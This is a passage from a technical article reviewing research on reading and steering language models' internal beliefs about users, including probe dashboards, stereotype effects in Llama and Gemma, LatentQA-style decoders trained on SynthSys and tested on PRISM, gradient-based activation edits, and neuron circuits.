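| Llama | Black | Hispanic people | 100% → 99% | 95% → 75% |

Stereotypes affected gender most consistently, weakening the reading of a stated gender in all three models. When a woman talked to Llama about stereotypically male interests, the probe read "male" 38.6% of the time. In Gemma, the most susceptible model, stereotypes also affected the reading of race for many groups. One of these effects also appeared in Gemma's answers to "What is my race?" After neutral topics, Gemma correctly named the race of Black users in about 72% of its replies, but after stereotypically Hispanic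 topics, it did so in only 18%. It never named "Hispanic" instead. To the user, this would look like forgetfulness or reticence, but a competing inference may have caused it.

The table also shows that the probe readings track the models' behaviour only loosely. When white users discuss stereotypically Asian things, Gemma's probe reading changes in two thirds of cases, but its answers barely change. When Black users discuss stereotypically Hispanic things, Llama's probe reading stays the same, but its answers name the stated identity 20 percentage points less often. A display based on these probes would raise a false alarm in the first case and miss the change in the second.

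Part of the mismatch may come from how the researchers scored the answers. They searched for explicit mentions of a group, so an answer that recommends a Lunar New Year festival without saying "Asian" does not count. They had a good reason, because an answer full of Korean food might just continue the topic of the conversation. But the rule misses some answers that do presuppose an identity. It also misses Llama's tendency to suggest budget options to users who have said they have a low income.

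### Steering back to the stated identity

To counter the stereotypes, Neplenbroek and colleagues used the dashboard's steering method with their own probes. They added the weight vector for the user's stated identity to ten consecutive later layers of each model, multiplied by a strength $N$ that they chose for each model based on its output quality. $N$ was 1 for Llama, 2 for OLMo and 200 for Gemma, whose probe weights were about a hundred times smaller.

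They measured the result in part by *surprisal*, the negative logarithm of the probability the model assigns to a word. After the words "I think the gender of this user is", a low surprisal for "female" means that the model assigns that word a high probability. With steering, the stated group had the lowest surprisal of all the groups in more than 77% of conversations, and for many groups this was true in every conversation. The models also named the stated identity more often in their answers, including OLMo, which tended to lose track of what the user had said without steering.

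This is a kind of control, but both measures are biased in the method's favour. The probes' directions come from the end of that same unfinished sentence, where the model is about to name a group. A direction that only made the word "female" more likely would lower the word's surprisal and also put it into more answers. The results at higher strengths are consistent with this. As $N$ grew, Gemma's answers included the user's group more and more often, until they broke down into nothing but its name. Moderate steering may well change something closer to a belief, but showing that would require answers that presuppose the identity without naming it, such as the choice of a pronoun in a story or the price of a suggested hotel. Pronouns did count in the tests for gender, so those results are somewhat more convincing than the ones for race.

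Most users never state their race or income, and the method failed at a task that may matter more, keeping the model neutral toward them. Neplenbroek and colleagues tried to do this by steering toward the "no information" class. The surprisal measure improved for some attributes, but in answers to indirect questions, the stereotyped group generally came up more often than it did without steering.

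One possible reason is that the class has no clear meaning inside the model. The probe learned it from greetings such as "Hi, how are you?", and what those greetings share may have little to do with an absence of beliefs about the user. Another possible reason is that adding a vector makes the activations more like those for a bare greeting without removing what the model inferred from the miso soup. Whatever the cause, the remedy works only for people who state the attribute, so someone who wants to avoid a stereotype about her race would first have to disclose her race.

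### What the labels stood for

The 2024 dashboard is best read as a first demonstration that a simple probe could find information about the user in an open chatbot's activations, and that shifting the activations along a probe's direction could change the chatbot's answers. It also gave an early sign that a probe that reads accurately does not necessarily steer well. The claim that the probes had found the chatbot's model of the user was less secure, because of what they had learned to predict.

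The probe's training labels recorded which user the generating model had been told to imagine. This could differ from what the chatbot believed about the user. Suppose the generating model wrote an "older adult" who asks about repairing a transistor radio, and LLaMa2Chat took the user for a young hobbyist and answered accordingly. Training would still push the probe to read "older adult". Neplenbroek and colleagues used stated identities instead of imagined users, which removed the stereotypes from the training data, but the model may still go on to assume something else about the user. Neither set of labels measured what the first section calls the revealed belief.

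Later researchers, including Choi and colleagues, instead judged their decoders by the revealed belief. Probes trained on cues did poorly by that standard on natural conversations, but linear probes remained a useful baseline for later decoders.

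## Training a decoder to answer questions about the user

The 2024 dashboard could show a user's age or gender but not their religion or marital status, because nobody had trained probes for those. *LatentQA* (Pan, Chen and Steinhardt, 2026) describes how to train a decoder that accepts any question in ordinary language. The method first circulated in 2024, and a year later Choi and colleagues adapted it to read what Llama 3.1 believes about its users.

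### Patching activations into a copy of the model

The decoder begins as a copy of the subject model. Researchers run the subject model on a prompt and save its activations, for example at the fifty tokens of a user's message. They give the decoder fifty question marks followed by a question, such as "What is the assistant's persona?" As the decoder processes the question marks, the researchers replace its activations at those positions with the saved ones, a step called *patching*. The decoder's remaining layers use the patched vectors as context for the question, much as they would use a preceding paragraph, and the decoder writes its answer.

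Two earlier methods, SelfIE and Patchscopes, patched activations into a copy of the model without training the copy. The results were often brittle, because a vector from the middle of a model is unlike anything the copy normally receives in its first layers. Pan and colleagues therefore fine-tuned the copy on activations paired with questions and correct answers. Barez and colleagues agree that this training addresses the mismatch, but they say it is still an open problem how far the learned translation from activations to words generalizes.

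The training examples need activations that contain something worth asking about. A model answers a prompt such as "What color is the sky?" in its default style, so Pan and colleagues put an instruction before it, such as one to imagine being a pirate. The model then answers "It be blue, matey", and a suitable training question is how the assistant will speak, with "Like a pirate" as the correct answer. OpenAI's o1-preview wrote the questions and answers. The dataset had 16,732 examples in three categories, none of them specifically about the user: 3,359 gave the model a persona, 4,670 gave it a goal, and 8,703 had questions about information in the prompt.

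A decoder could solve the pirate example by finding the word "pirate" in the activations of the instruction. To prevent this, Pan and colleagues often withheld those activations and patched in only the ones from the question about the sky. The decoder can still do the task because attention has already copied some information about the pirate instruction into the activations of later tokens, such as "sky".

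Pan and colleagues also had to choose which layer of the subject model to read activations from and which layer of the decoder to insert them into. They tried 25 combinations on Llama 3 8B, which has 32 layers, and compared the loss (the average surprisal of the correct answer) on held-out questions. Reading from layer 15 and writing into layer 0 gave the lowest loss, 1.013, while the worst combination gave 1.564. They suggest that the middle layers contain the richest meaning, and that inserting activations at the start leaves the decoder the most layers to process them.

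One of their tests resembles the problem of reading a user model. They secretly instructed Llama to play one of 25 scientists, gave the decoder only the activations from the user's side of the conversation, and had GPT-4o choose a name based on the decoder's answers. This beat GPT-4 by 18.7 percentage points, even though GPT-4 could read the whole conversation, including Llama's replies. The advantage shrank to 2.7 points with a more varied, easier list of characters.

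In another test, the decoder had to answer factual questions about something a phrase referred to. It named a country's currency correctly in 86.9% of cases, compared with 17.7% for a linear probe, but the probe was better at naming an athlete's position (75.9% against 65.2%). Because the decoder is itself a language model that has learned that Italy uses the euro, a correct answer shows that the activations identify Italy, but the decoder may have supplied the currency itself. Likewise, a decoder that gives a user's nationality may be making an inference that the subject model never made.

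Pan and colleagues acknowledge a related risk that the decoder may hallucinate, because nobody has an independent record of what a set of activations means. They take its accuracy on questions with known answers as evidence that it mostly does not hallucinate. They also caution that their three types of training data may not be diverse enough.

### Labelling conversations by the model's own answers

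To train a decoder for user models, researchers need conversations in which they know what the subject model believes about the user. Choi and colleagues built a dataset called SynthSys for this purpose. They began with 80 attributes, such as marital status and how often the user exercises, each with 3 to 20 possible values. For every value they generated *system prompts*, the instructions a chatbot receives before a conversation starts. Some prompts state the value outright and others only imply it, for instance by saying that the user is a mother of two. They also generated user messages that are hard to answer well without knowing the attribute. In one example, the system prompt describes someone who exercises a few times a month, and the user asks how many calories to eat per day.

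They used 74 attributes for training and held out six for testing: gender, age group, religious affiliation, geographic region, employment status and marital status.

A system prompt that describes a European user doesn't guarantee that the model will answer as if the user were European. Choi and colleagues therefore sampled two answers from the subject model for each pair of system prompt and user message. They then asked GPT-4.1-mini, acting as a judge, which value of the attribute each answer assumed, with "none of the above" among the options. The judge answered ten times per response, with the options in a different order each time (six times for gender), and gave a probability for every option. The revealed belief is the average of these probabilities:

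$$p(a) = \frac{1}{Nm}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\sum_{j=1}^{m} p_{\text{judge}}(a \mid y_n, j)$$

Here $y_n$ is the *n*-th of the $N = 2$ answers, and $j$ runs over the $m = 10$ orderings of the options.

Suppose the system prompt describes a user who lives in Europe, and she asks where to spend a long weekend. The first answer recommends Bruges and Lyon, and the judge gives Europe an average probability of 0.90. The second answer is mostly advice about booking early, and the judge gives Europe 0.34. The revealed belief then assigns Europe a probability of 0.62.

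An example enters the dataset if it meets two conditions, where $a$ is the value that the system prompt conveys:

$$\arg\max_{a'} p(a') = a \qquad \text{and} \qquad p(a) > p_{\text{base}}(a) + 0.01$$

The first condition requires the intended value to be the most probable. The second compares its probability with a baseline, $p_{\text{base}}$, which Choi and colleagues measured by repeating the procedure with an empty system prompt. Without this comparison, the dataset would fill with the model's default assumptions. Llama tends to assume that a user lives in the United States, for example, so its answers would often match a system prompt about an American user even if the prompt had no effect.

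The table applies both conditions to invented probabilities for the question about the long weekend.

| Continent in system prompt | Its probability | Most probable value | Baseline for that continent | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Europe | 0.62 | Europe | 0.10 | Kept |
| Asia | 0.30 | North America | 0.04 | Dropped, because Asia is not the most probable value |
| North America | 0.70 | North America | 0.695 | Dropped, because 0.70 is below 0.705 |
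| North America | 0.82 | North America | 0.695 | Kept |

The margin of 0.01 is small for a measurement based on two answers. If a system prompt about a North American user had no effect, the probability measured with it and the baseline would be two noisy estimates of the same quantity, and the first would exceed the second by more than 0.01 almost half the time. So many default assumptions probably remain in the data. Their labels are correct, since the model does answer as if the user were North American, but the decoder could learn from them to guess the usual assumption without relying on the activations.

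About one in five examples passed the filter for Llama 3.1 8B (78,964 of 399,232) and about one in four for Llama 3.1 70B (109,514 of 421,632). The two datasets differ because the filter depends on each model's own answers. In every example that passed, the model's belief agrees with what the system prompt conveyed. The training data therefore contain no mistaken beliefs about users, and a decoder could fit the data equally well by recovering the model's belief or the truth.

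### Activations from the user's message only

Like Pan and colleagues, Choi and colleagues wanted to keep the decoder from reading the answer in the system prompt, so they gave it activations from the user's message only. In the exercise example, the decoder must recover "monthly" from the activations of a question about calories that anyone could have asked. It can succeed only if the subject model carried that information forward from the system prompt while processing the question.

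In *Predictive Concept Decoders*, Huang, Choi and colleagues (2025) give some idea of what such activations contain. They reused the SynthSys data for the 8B model, training on 78 attributes and holding out gender and age. They reduced each token's vector to 16 active concepts from a learned list of 32,768 before passing it to their decoder, and automatically labelled each concept according to the text that activates it most strongly. In one example, the system prompt implied that the user was male, and the user asked about signs of a hormonal imbalance. The active concepts included some labelled as the names "Jeff" and "Luis", although the user's message mentioned no man. In another, the system prompt described the user as a woman, and a question about brain fog activated a concept associated with words such as "she" and "girl".

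With enough preliminary training on web text, this restricted decoder was about as accurate on multiple-choice questions about the held-out attributes as a LatentQA decoder with access to the full activations. So a short list of concepts per token seems to be enough to decode gender and age. The labels of individual concepts are less reliable, because a concept labelled "Jeff" may also respond to many other things.

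### Building and training the decoder

Choi and colleagues used two stronger language models, OpenAI's o3 and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, to turn each example into questions. These models first checked that the subject model's answer reflected the attribute, since the original judge sometimes made mistakes. They then wrote four questions and answers per example. One set mixed open, yes-or-no and multiple-choice questions that varied in directness, and another used only multiple choice. Each set contained about 245,000 questions for the 8B model and about 353,000 for the 70B model.

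The decoder receives the saved activations $h_i$ in place of a row of question marks, followed by a question $q_i$, and training makes the correct response $r_i$ more probable. In other words, it minimizes

$$\mathcal{L} = -\,\mathbb{E}_i\big[\log p_{\text{decoder}}(r_i \mid q_i, h_i)\big]$$

Choi and colleagues made the decoder a copy of the subject model because their earlier work suggested that a model can interpret its own activations better than other models can. They fine-tuned it with LoRA, which leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a much smaller set of added ones. They applied LoRA to both the attention modules and the MLPs, with rank 16 and alpha 32. They trained for 5,000 steps of 64 examples each, using AdamW with a weight decay of 0.01 and a learning rate that fell from $10^{-4}$ to $10^{-5}$. They trained the 8B decoder on one H100 GPU and the 70B decoder on eight.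 They trained each decoder three times with the examples in different orders and averaged the results.

They compared two main ways of connecting the models. The *middle-to-0* layout, which follows Pan and colleagues, takes the residual stream from one middle layer (15 in the 8B model, 40 in the 70B model) and inserts it at layer 0 of the decoder. The *all-to-all* layout takes the residual stream at every layer and inserts each vector at the same layer of the decoder. This gives the decoder information about how the subject model processed the message from the first layer to the last, and avoids inserting a middle-layer vector where the decoder normally processes an early-layer one.

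Transluce published four trained decoders in March 2026, so other researchers can repeat the tests on the smaller model. For each of the two layouts, one decoder was trained with the held-out attributes and one without them.

### Tests on synthetic and real users

Choi and colleagues tested the decoders on three kinds of data, each less similar to the training data than the one before. The following table shows the tests they ran on the 8B model.

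| Test data | Source of the clue | Attributes | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| SynthSys | A system prompt hidden from the decoder | The six held-out attributes | Revealed belief |
| SelfDescribe | The user's description of herself | Gender, country, occupation, religion | Revealed belief |
| PRISM, gender | A real conversation | Gender | Revealed belief, and separately the survey answer |
| PRISM, other attributes | A real conversation | Age group, region, employment, marital status | Survey answer |

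SelfDescribe is also synthetic, but the user supplies the clue. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4o-mini wrote 4,000 stereotypical first-person descriptions, 1,000 for each attribute. For example, one user can't start the day without kimchi stew, which suggests that she is Korean. Each description ends with a request for an imaginary Wikipedia infobox about the user. To find Llama's revealed belief, Choi and colleagues wrote the infobox up to the entry for "country" or another attribute and had Llama complete it ten times. They kept an example if the most probable value matched the intended one, which left 2,666 examples for the 8B model and 2,585 for the 70B model. Country, occupation and religion each have more than 60 possible values, many more than the attributes in SynthSys.

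*The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024) contains 8,011 conversations between 21 language models and 1,500 real people born in 75 countries. Participants chose their own topics, but two thirds of the conversations were supposed to concern their values or something controversial. The conversations averaged 3.4 turns, and the models were instructed to keep each reply to 50 words. The participants all spoke English and were disproportionately white, Western and educated. Data collection ended in 2023, before Llama 3.1 existed, so Llama is processing transcripts of other models' conversations.

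Choi and colleagues compared the decoder with two simpler methods: asking the subject model directly, either in free text ("What gender do you think I am?") or with a list of options, and training a linear probe for each attribute. A probe needs an input of fixed size, so they used the middle-layer activations at the last five tokens before the model's reply, which mark the start of the assistant's turn and are the same in every conversation. They trained some probes on SynthSys and others on part of the test data.

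The decoder answered multiple-choice questions about what the model believed about the user. Choi and colleagues averaged the decoder's probabilities across several wordings and option orders, and took the most probable value as its answer. The decoder received activations from the user's message for SynthSys and SelfDescribe, and from the user's last message for PRISM.

### Where the decoder did better, and where asking was enough

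For the 8B model, decoders that had never trained on the six held-out attributes did about as well as asking the model in free text, or better, on every group of tests except country, occupation and religion in SelfDescribe, where asking did better. Asking with a list of options also often worked well. Choi and colleagues suspect this is because Meta had not trained this small model thoroughly to refuse such questions. A decoder adds little if a user has made her nationality obvious and the model will name it when asked.

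Direct questions worked less well for gender, where the 70B decoder did at least as well as asking Llama in every dataset. The 70B decoder also generally read its subject model better than the 8B decoder read the smaller one, although the filtered test sets differed.

Decoders trained on all 80 attributes outperformed linear probes trained on the same SynthSys data. For the PRISM attributes other than gender, they also outperformed probes trained on PRISM itself. Choi and colleagues take this as an argument against training a separate probe for every attribute, since a probe tends to fail when the format of the conversation changes. But the decoder received activations from the user's whole message, and in the all-to-all layout from every layer, while the probe received them from five tokens in one layer. Some of the decoder's advantage may therefore come from its larger input, and a probe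 that combined information from the whole message might narrow the gap.

Neither layout was clearly better at reading. A third version, which took each layer's attention keys and values as input instead of the residual stream, performed about as well at reading as the others. The choice of layout matters much more for steering.

The success on held-out attributes is also weaker evidence of generalization than the number of attributes suggests. For example, geographic region was held out, but continent was among the training attributes, and knowing one reveals much about the other. Gender and age group are less similar to the training attributes, but they are still facts about a user presented in a familiar format. *Activation Oracles* (2025), which describes a decoder meant for much broader use, points out that earlier work had not tested such decoders on tasks very different from their training.

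### Gender in real conversations

The synthetic tests, like the training data, are filtered to keep only examples in which the model's belief matches the intended attribute. A decoder that recovered the user's true attribute would therefore score as well as one that recovered the model's belief. To tell these decoders apart, researchers need conversations in which the model is wrong about the user. PRISM contains many of these because its clues are subtle.

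Measuring the revealed belief is much harder in PRISM, however, because when the evidence about a user is weak, the follow-up question can itself suggest an answer. When Choi and colleagues asked Llama to write a third-person story about the user, the main character was almost always female. For gender in the 8B model, asking for the Wikipedia infobox and for an imaginary obituary worked better. They sampled ten answers to each request and kept a conversation if both requests led to the same most probable gender, whether or not it was correct.

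On these conversations, the decoder matched the participant's reported gender in 61% of cases, while Llama gave the right gender in 56% when asked directly. The decoder matched Llama's revealed belief more often, in 73% of cases. It also predicted the revealed belief better than a linear probe trained on participants' actual genders, even though the probe was trained on PRISM conversations and the decoder only on synthetic ones.

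The decoder's answers about gender agreed with Llama more often than with the survey, which is the study's best evidence that the decoder reads something closer to Llama's belief than to the truth. If it had just been good at working out a person's gender from what they wrote, it should have agreed with the survey at least as often as with Llama. A probe trained on survey answers learns to correct for Llama's mistakes where it can, which makes it worse at predicting what Llama will do.

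The result has several weaknesses. Choi and colleagues also trained a probe on the revealed beliefs, but they claim only that the decoder beats the probe trained on survey answers. The decoder in this comparison also appears to be the version trained on all 80 attributes, including gender. If so, the 73% shows that it can transfer from synthetic prompts to real conversations, but doesn't show whether it can transfer to an attribute it wasn't trained on. And since almost all answers are "male" or "female", a decoder that always named the gender Llama assumes most often would be right more than half the time.

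The two requests are also unlike the ordinary questions in SynthSys. An obituary is hard to write without pronouns, so Llama has to pick a gender even if it had no belief about it. The user's gender might not affect its answer at all when the same person asks for advice on paying off a credit card. The measured belief may therefore be closer to a forced guess than to an assumption that affects everyday answers.

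The results for Llama 3.1 70B are little evidence that the decoder can tell men from women. The decoder gave the participant's reported gender in 47% of conversations, compared with 26% and 6% when Llama was asked directly. But Kirk and colleagues balanced most of their samples by gender as far as they could, so a program that always answered "female" would be right about half the time. Llama probably declined to guess in many of its direct answers, so much of the decoder's advantage may come from naming a gender more often.

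The 47% also doesn't establish whether the decoder reads the larger model's beliefs. Choi and colleagues found no requests for the 70B model that were free of heavy bias, and none for any attribute other than gender in either model. They therefore scored all these readings against the survey, where a decoder's error looks the same as a correct report of Llama's own mistake. The evidence that the decoder follows the model's belief in real conversations is limited to one attribute in one small model, measured with two requests.

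### How much the training data mattered

To test the effect of filtering, Choi and colleagues trained another 8B decoder on the unfiltered examples. Its accuracy was generally similar to or lower than the original's, and often declined during training. One explanation is that the unfiltered labels describe what the system prompt conveyed even when Llama ignored it, so the decoder learns to report beliefs that Llama does not have. But Choi and colleagues note that filtering also removes badly written examples. Nobody has yet separated the two effects, for instance by keeping the well-written examples in which Llama ignored the system prompt and labelling them with the belief it revealed.

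They also tested whether a decoder needs training examples about users. They trained one on the general dataset by Pan and colleagues, which contains personas, goals and questions about information in a prompt. Training took only about 500 steps, a tenth as many as for the specialized decoders. The general decoder did somewhat worse than the specialized ones on SynthSys, about as well on PRISM, and came close to a perfect score on SelfDescribe.

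The general decoder probably scores so well on SelfDescribe because more than half of its training dataset teaches it to answer questions about information in the prompt, which is much the same task. In SelfDescribe, the clue is in the user's description, and the decoder receives that description's activations. SynthSys is harder because the clue is in a system prompt whose activations the decoder never receives, and specialized training did help there. The near-perfect score on SelfDescribe therefore reflects how easy the dataset is at least as much as how good the general decoder is. However, Choi and colleagues also used SelfDescribe to test steering, and in those tests the general decoder did much worse than the specialized ones.

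## Using the trained decoder to change the model's behaviour

If Llama wrongly infers that a user in Beirut is Swiss, a dashboard should let her correct the entry and get answers that fit Lebanon. Each linear probe in the 2024 dashboard supplied a direction to add to the activations. A decoder that answers in words supplies no such direction, but it can still be used for steering by adapting its training procedure. Training adjusts the decoder's weights until it gives the right answers about a fixed set of activations. To steer the model, Choi and colleagues instead kept the decoder's weights fixed and changed the activations until the decoder gave the answers they wanted.

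Pan and colleagues had already used a decoder's loss to control models, for instance to make them less biased, but they changed the subject model's weights. Editing activations affects only one conversation and leaves the weights unchanged, so it suits corrections for a single user.

### From Switzerland to Lebanon

Choi and colleagues illustrate the method with a change of country from Switzerland to Lebanon. Suppose a user has described her fondue evenings and weekend hikes above Zermatt, and Llama enters "Switzerland" as the country in an infobox about her. GPT-5.1 then writes five free-text and five multiple-choice questions, with answers that treat her as Lebanese. One asks which country the assistant thinks the user lives in (Lebanon), and another asks which language she speaks (Arabic). The wrong options in a multiple-choice question must include one that fits the original country,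 such as German in the question about language, so that the decoder has to choose between the old belief and the new one.

Llama processes the user's message once, and the researchers save the activations $h$. They give these to the decoder together with each question $q_i$ and compute how probable the desired answers $r_i$ are on average:

$$J(h) = \frac{1}{10}\sum_{i=1}^{10} \log p_{\text{decoder}}(r_i \mid q_i, h)$$

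At the start $J$ is low, because the activations come from a message about fondue. The gradient of $J$ with respect to $h$ gives the direction in which a small change to each number in the activations would make the Lebanese answers more probable. The researchers take a small step in that direction, recompute the gradient and repeat, for 20 steps. They use Adam, a standard optimizer that scales the step for each number separately, with a step size of 0.003. Adam rarely moves a number by much more than the step size, so few numbers will have shifted by more than about 0.06 after 20 steps.

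Llama then processes the same message about fondue and Zermatt again, with the edited activations in place of the original ones. If it now writes "Lebanon" in the infobox, its behaviour has followed the edit.

### Measuring whether the behaviour followed

Choi and colleagues ran this test on Llama 3.1 8B with the self-descriptions from SelfDescribe. For each of country, occupation and religion, they averaged over seven pairs of original and target values, with up to ten users per pair. For gender, they measured the probability that Llama would put the target value in the infobox. For the other attributes, they had Llama write five completions and GPT-4.1-mini judge which value each one implied. The control score is the probability of the target value after the last step, averaged over users and three training runs of the decoder.

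Infobox entries test only a narrow kind of behaviour. A model could write "Lebanon" in the "country" field and still direct the user to a Swiss pharmacy when she asks where to buy medicine. Filling in the field is closer to stating a belief than to acting on one, so these scores are weaker evidence about everyday answers than the word "control" suggests.

Decoder-control alignment also takes a graded form here. At each of the 20 steps, Choi and colleagues recorded Llama's belief and the decoder's prediction. They took the dot product of the two lists and divided by 20. If each entry in a list is a set of probabilities over all the possible values $a$, the calculation is

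$$\text{alignment} = \frac{1}{20}\sum_{t=1}^{20}\sum_{a} p^{\text{subject}}_t(a)\; p^{\text{decoder}}_t(a)$$

The following invented example has four steps and two possible countries, Lebanon and Switzerland. It gives the probability of Lebanon according to the decoder and according to Llama's answers, first for an edit that works and then for one that does not.

| Step | Decoder | Llama, working edit | Product | Llama, failing edit | Product |
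|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 0.0 | 0.90 | 0.0 | 0.90 |
| 2 | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.42 | 0.0 | 0.10 |
| 3 | 1.0 | 0.8 | 0.80 | 0.1 | 0.10 |
| 4 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.00 | 0.1 | 0.10 |
| Average | | | 0.78 | | 0.30 |

In step 2 of the working edit, for example, the product is 0.9 × 0.4 for Lebanon plus 0.1 × 0.6 for Switzerland, or 0.42. The description by Choi and colleagues would also fit a simpler calculation that uses only the probability of the target, which would give 0.54 and 0.05 here. The ranking would stay the same, but the agreement on Switzerland in step 1 would no longer count.

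The working edit ends with perfect control but scores only 0.78, because Llama's answers lag behind the decoder's. Uncertainty also lowers the score. If the decoder and Llama both give three countries probabilities of 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2, they agree exactly, but the dot product of their probabilities is only 0.44. A low score can therefore mean that the decoder misreads the edited activations, that Llama's answers lag behind the decoder's, or that both spread their probability over several answers.

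### One middle layer or every layer

The two decoder layouts were about equally good at reading but differed sharply in steering. With the decoder that takes activations from every layer, the reading switched to the target almost at once, and Llama's answers shifted toward it more gradually. By the last step, control was good for gender and for most pairs of values in the other attributes. With the decoder that takes activations only from layer 15, the readings changed much as before, but Llama's behaviour changed far less, and both control and alignment scores were poor for every attribute.

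Choi and colleagues explain that the lag occurs because the procedure optimizes the decoder's answers directly and affects Llama's answers only indirectly. The edit and the later test of the decoder use different questions about the same attribute.

Even the all-layer decoder had weaker alignment for attributes other than gender. Some of this gap probably comes from the measurement. Gender has three possible values in these tests and country has 62, so probability can spread across more values for country, which lowers the product. Choi and colleagues could also read Llama's belief about gender directly from its next-word probabilities, but they estimated its belief about country roughly, from five sampled completions. They note that this makes the curves for the other attributes less smooth. But some of the gap may be real, in which case the readings for country would be less trustworthy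 after an edit, even when the edit works.

### Why the middle-layer decoder steers badly

Choi and colleagues did not test what causes the difference between the layouts. The middle-layer edit may come too late. Attention carries information from the user's message to later tokens at every layer, and an edit at layer 15 changes only what is carried above that layer. The tokens where Llama begins its reply could already have picked up "Switzerland" from unedited activations in roughly the first half of the network.

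Another variant of the decoder makes this explanation less convincing. In an attention module, each token has a *key*, which helps determine how strongly later tokens attend to it, and a *value*, which is the information they receive from it. Later tokens get information from the user's message only through these keys and values. Choi and colleagues trained a decoder on the keys and values of every layer, so its edits could reach everything that Llama's reply draws from the message. This decoder read user attributes about as well as the residual-stream decoder, but its edits failed to control Llama, doing no better than the middle-layer decoder's.

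The edits also differ in size. Llama 3.1 8B has 32 layers, so the all-layer edit changes 32 times as many numbers per token as the middle-layer edit, and each number can change by up to the same amount. A shift of 0.06 is also relatively large in the early layers, where the residual stream vectors are usually smaller because few layers have added to them. The all-layer edit may therefore work partly because it is stronger. The key-value edit is evidence against this explanation too, since it changes 16 times as many numbers as the middle-layer edit, but a given shift may matter less in a key than in the residual stream. Repeating the experiment with larger steps for the weaker decoders would show how much of the difference comes from the strength of the edit.

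Another possibility is that the gradient steps change the decoder's output without altering anything that Llama uses. The decoder is a large neural network, and small, well-chosen changes to such a network's input can often reverse its output. Steering looks for the changes that most affect the decoder's answers, so if the decoder relies on some by-product of the user's nationality, steering can alter that by-product without changing Llama's belief. This would explain why the middle-layer decoder's reading changes so readily while the infobox stays the same.

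Research on probes gives reason to take this seriously. *Competence-Based Analysis of Language Models* (2023), which uses gradients to edit activations against a probe, makes it a condition of the method that the probe rely on the model's own representation of a property and not on spurious information. *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models* (2023) shows how much the choice of probe can matter even when the probe is linear. Its experiments reflect the activations across the plane that separates the probe's two classes:

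$$h' = h - 2\,\big(w \cdot (h - \mu)\big)\,w$$

Here $w$ is the probe's weight vector, scaled to length one, and $\mu$ is the average activation in the probe's training data. The edit affected the model's output significantly more when $w$ was the difference between the average activations of the two classes than when it came from logistic regression, a standard way to train a classifier. Logistic regression fits $w$ to separate the classes as well as possible, so $w$ may rely on features the model does not use.

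This explanation also leaves unclear why the all-layer decoder should be harder to fool. One possible reason is that this decoder is a fine-tuned copy of Llama and receives each vector at the layer where Llama itself would process it, so a change that affects the decoder is more likely to affect Llama too. The middle-layer decoder instead learned to translate layer 15 vectors that it receives at layer 0, and it may be sensitive to changes that matter only for that task. But the key-value decoder also matches layers, and it failed. None of these explanations alone accounts for the results of all three decoders.

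These methods train the decoder only to answer questions about unedited activations, without rewarding successful edits, so its usefulness for steering is a by-product. *User Model Extraction via Belief Self-Distillation* (2026) instead trains a single vector both to be read and to be written back into the model.

### Side effects of a stronger edit

When an edit gives only weak control over the model's behaviour, strengthening it can also change properties it was meant to leave alone. *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?* (2024) compares several ways of editing activations, including gradient-based ones, by how completely they change the intended property (*completeness*) and how well they leave other properties unchanged (*selectivity*). For every method, selectivity fell once the edit became strong enough, and a score combining the two measures levelled off or declined.

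The control scores for Llama measure only completeness. They count an edit as successful if "Lebanon" appears in the infobox, even if the edit also changes the user's assumed occupation or makes the text worse. Some further changes would be appropriate, since a model that believes a user lives in Lebanon should also adjust which language it expects her to speak. A change in her assumed religion would be harder to justify. Anyone building a dashboard would need to know which of these changes come with the correction, particularly for the all-layer edit, which intervenes in so much of the computation.

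### How the training data affected control

Choi and colleagues also tested steering with decoders trained on other data. The table compares all the variants.

| Activations | Training data | Reading | Control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Residual stream, every layer | Filtered SynthSys | Good | Good for most pairs |
| Residual stream, layer 15 | Filtered SynthSys | About as good | Poor |
| Keys and values, every layer | Filtered SynthSys | About as good | Poor |
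| Residual stream, every layer | General data by Pan and colleagues | Nearly perfect on SelfDescribe | Clearly worse |
| Residual stream, every layer | Unfiltered SynthSys | Similar or lower | Almost unchanged |

The gap between reading and control is clearest in the decoder trained on general data, which read the SelfDescribe users better than the specialized decoder but was worse at steering the model. Even with general data, taking activations from every layer gave better control than taking them from layer 15 alone. The choice of layers and the training data therefore both affect control, but neither effect is visible in the reading scores.

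One possible reason is that the general decoder, which was trained largely to report information from a prompt, recovers "fondue" from the activations and infers "Switzerland" itself. Changing the activations to push its answer toward "Lebanon" could then alter the traces of individual words and leave Llama's own inference intact. The specialized decoder was trained on messages that did not contain the clue, which gave it a stronger incentive to rely on what Llama had already inferred. But it was also trained on more questions, 320,000 (5,000 steps of 64) compared with about 64,000 (500 steps of 128) for the general decoder. Telling these explanations apart would require giving both decoders the same amount of training.

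More surprisingly, filtering the data improved reading somewhat but made almost no difference to control or alignment. Choi and colleagues leave explaining this to future work.

The choice of test may partly explain this, because Llama is right about every user in the filtered SelfDescribe data. Filtering should matter more when Llama is wrong, for example when it has inferred that a man is a woman and an edit has to start from that mistaken belief. The steering tests included no such users, although they are the ones who would most want to correct a dashboard.

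### Driving the model's own neurons

When the same decoder chooses an edit and measures its effect, the measurement is not fully independent of the edit. Choi and colleagues therefore also changed Llama's beliefs without using the decoder and checked whether the decoder's readings changed accordingly.

They did this by finding individual *neurons* that influence what Llama says about a user. A neuron is one of the thousands of numbers that an MLP computes internally before it adds its output to the residual stream. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, describe what appears to be the same method for finding them. They estimate the contribution of a neuron $v$ to the output as

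$$\text{score}(v) = v(x)\,\frac{\partial m}{\partial v}$$

where $v(x)$ is the neuron's activation on the input $x$, and $m$ measures how strongly the model favours its answer. They compute the gradient in a simplified version of the model that replaces the nonlinear operations with linear approximations valid for this input. A neuron scores high if it is active and if changing it would change the answer. The highest-scoring neurons form the *circuit* for that answer.

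A circuit can be small enough to manipulate by hand. For a question about the capital of the state that contains Dallas, the method found 257 neurons in Llama 3.1 8B, and Arora and colleagues picked 23 of them with meaningful descriptions. Suppressing the group associated with Texas made Llama name the capitals of other states. For most of 50 such questions, changing a single neuron made Llama's top answer the state instead of its capital.

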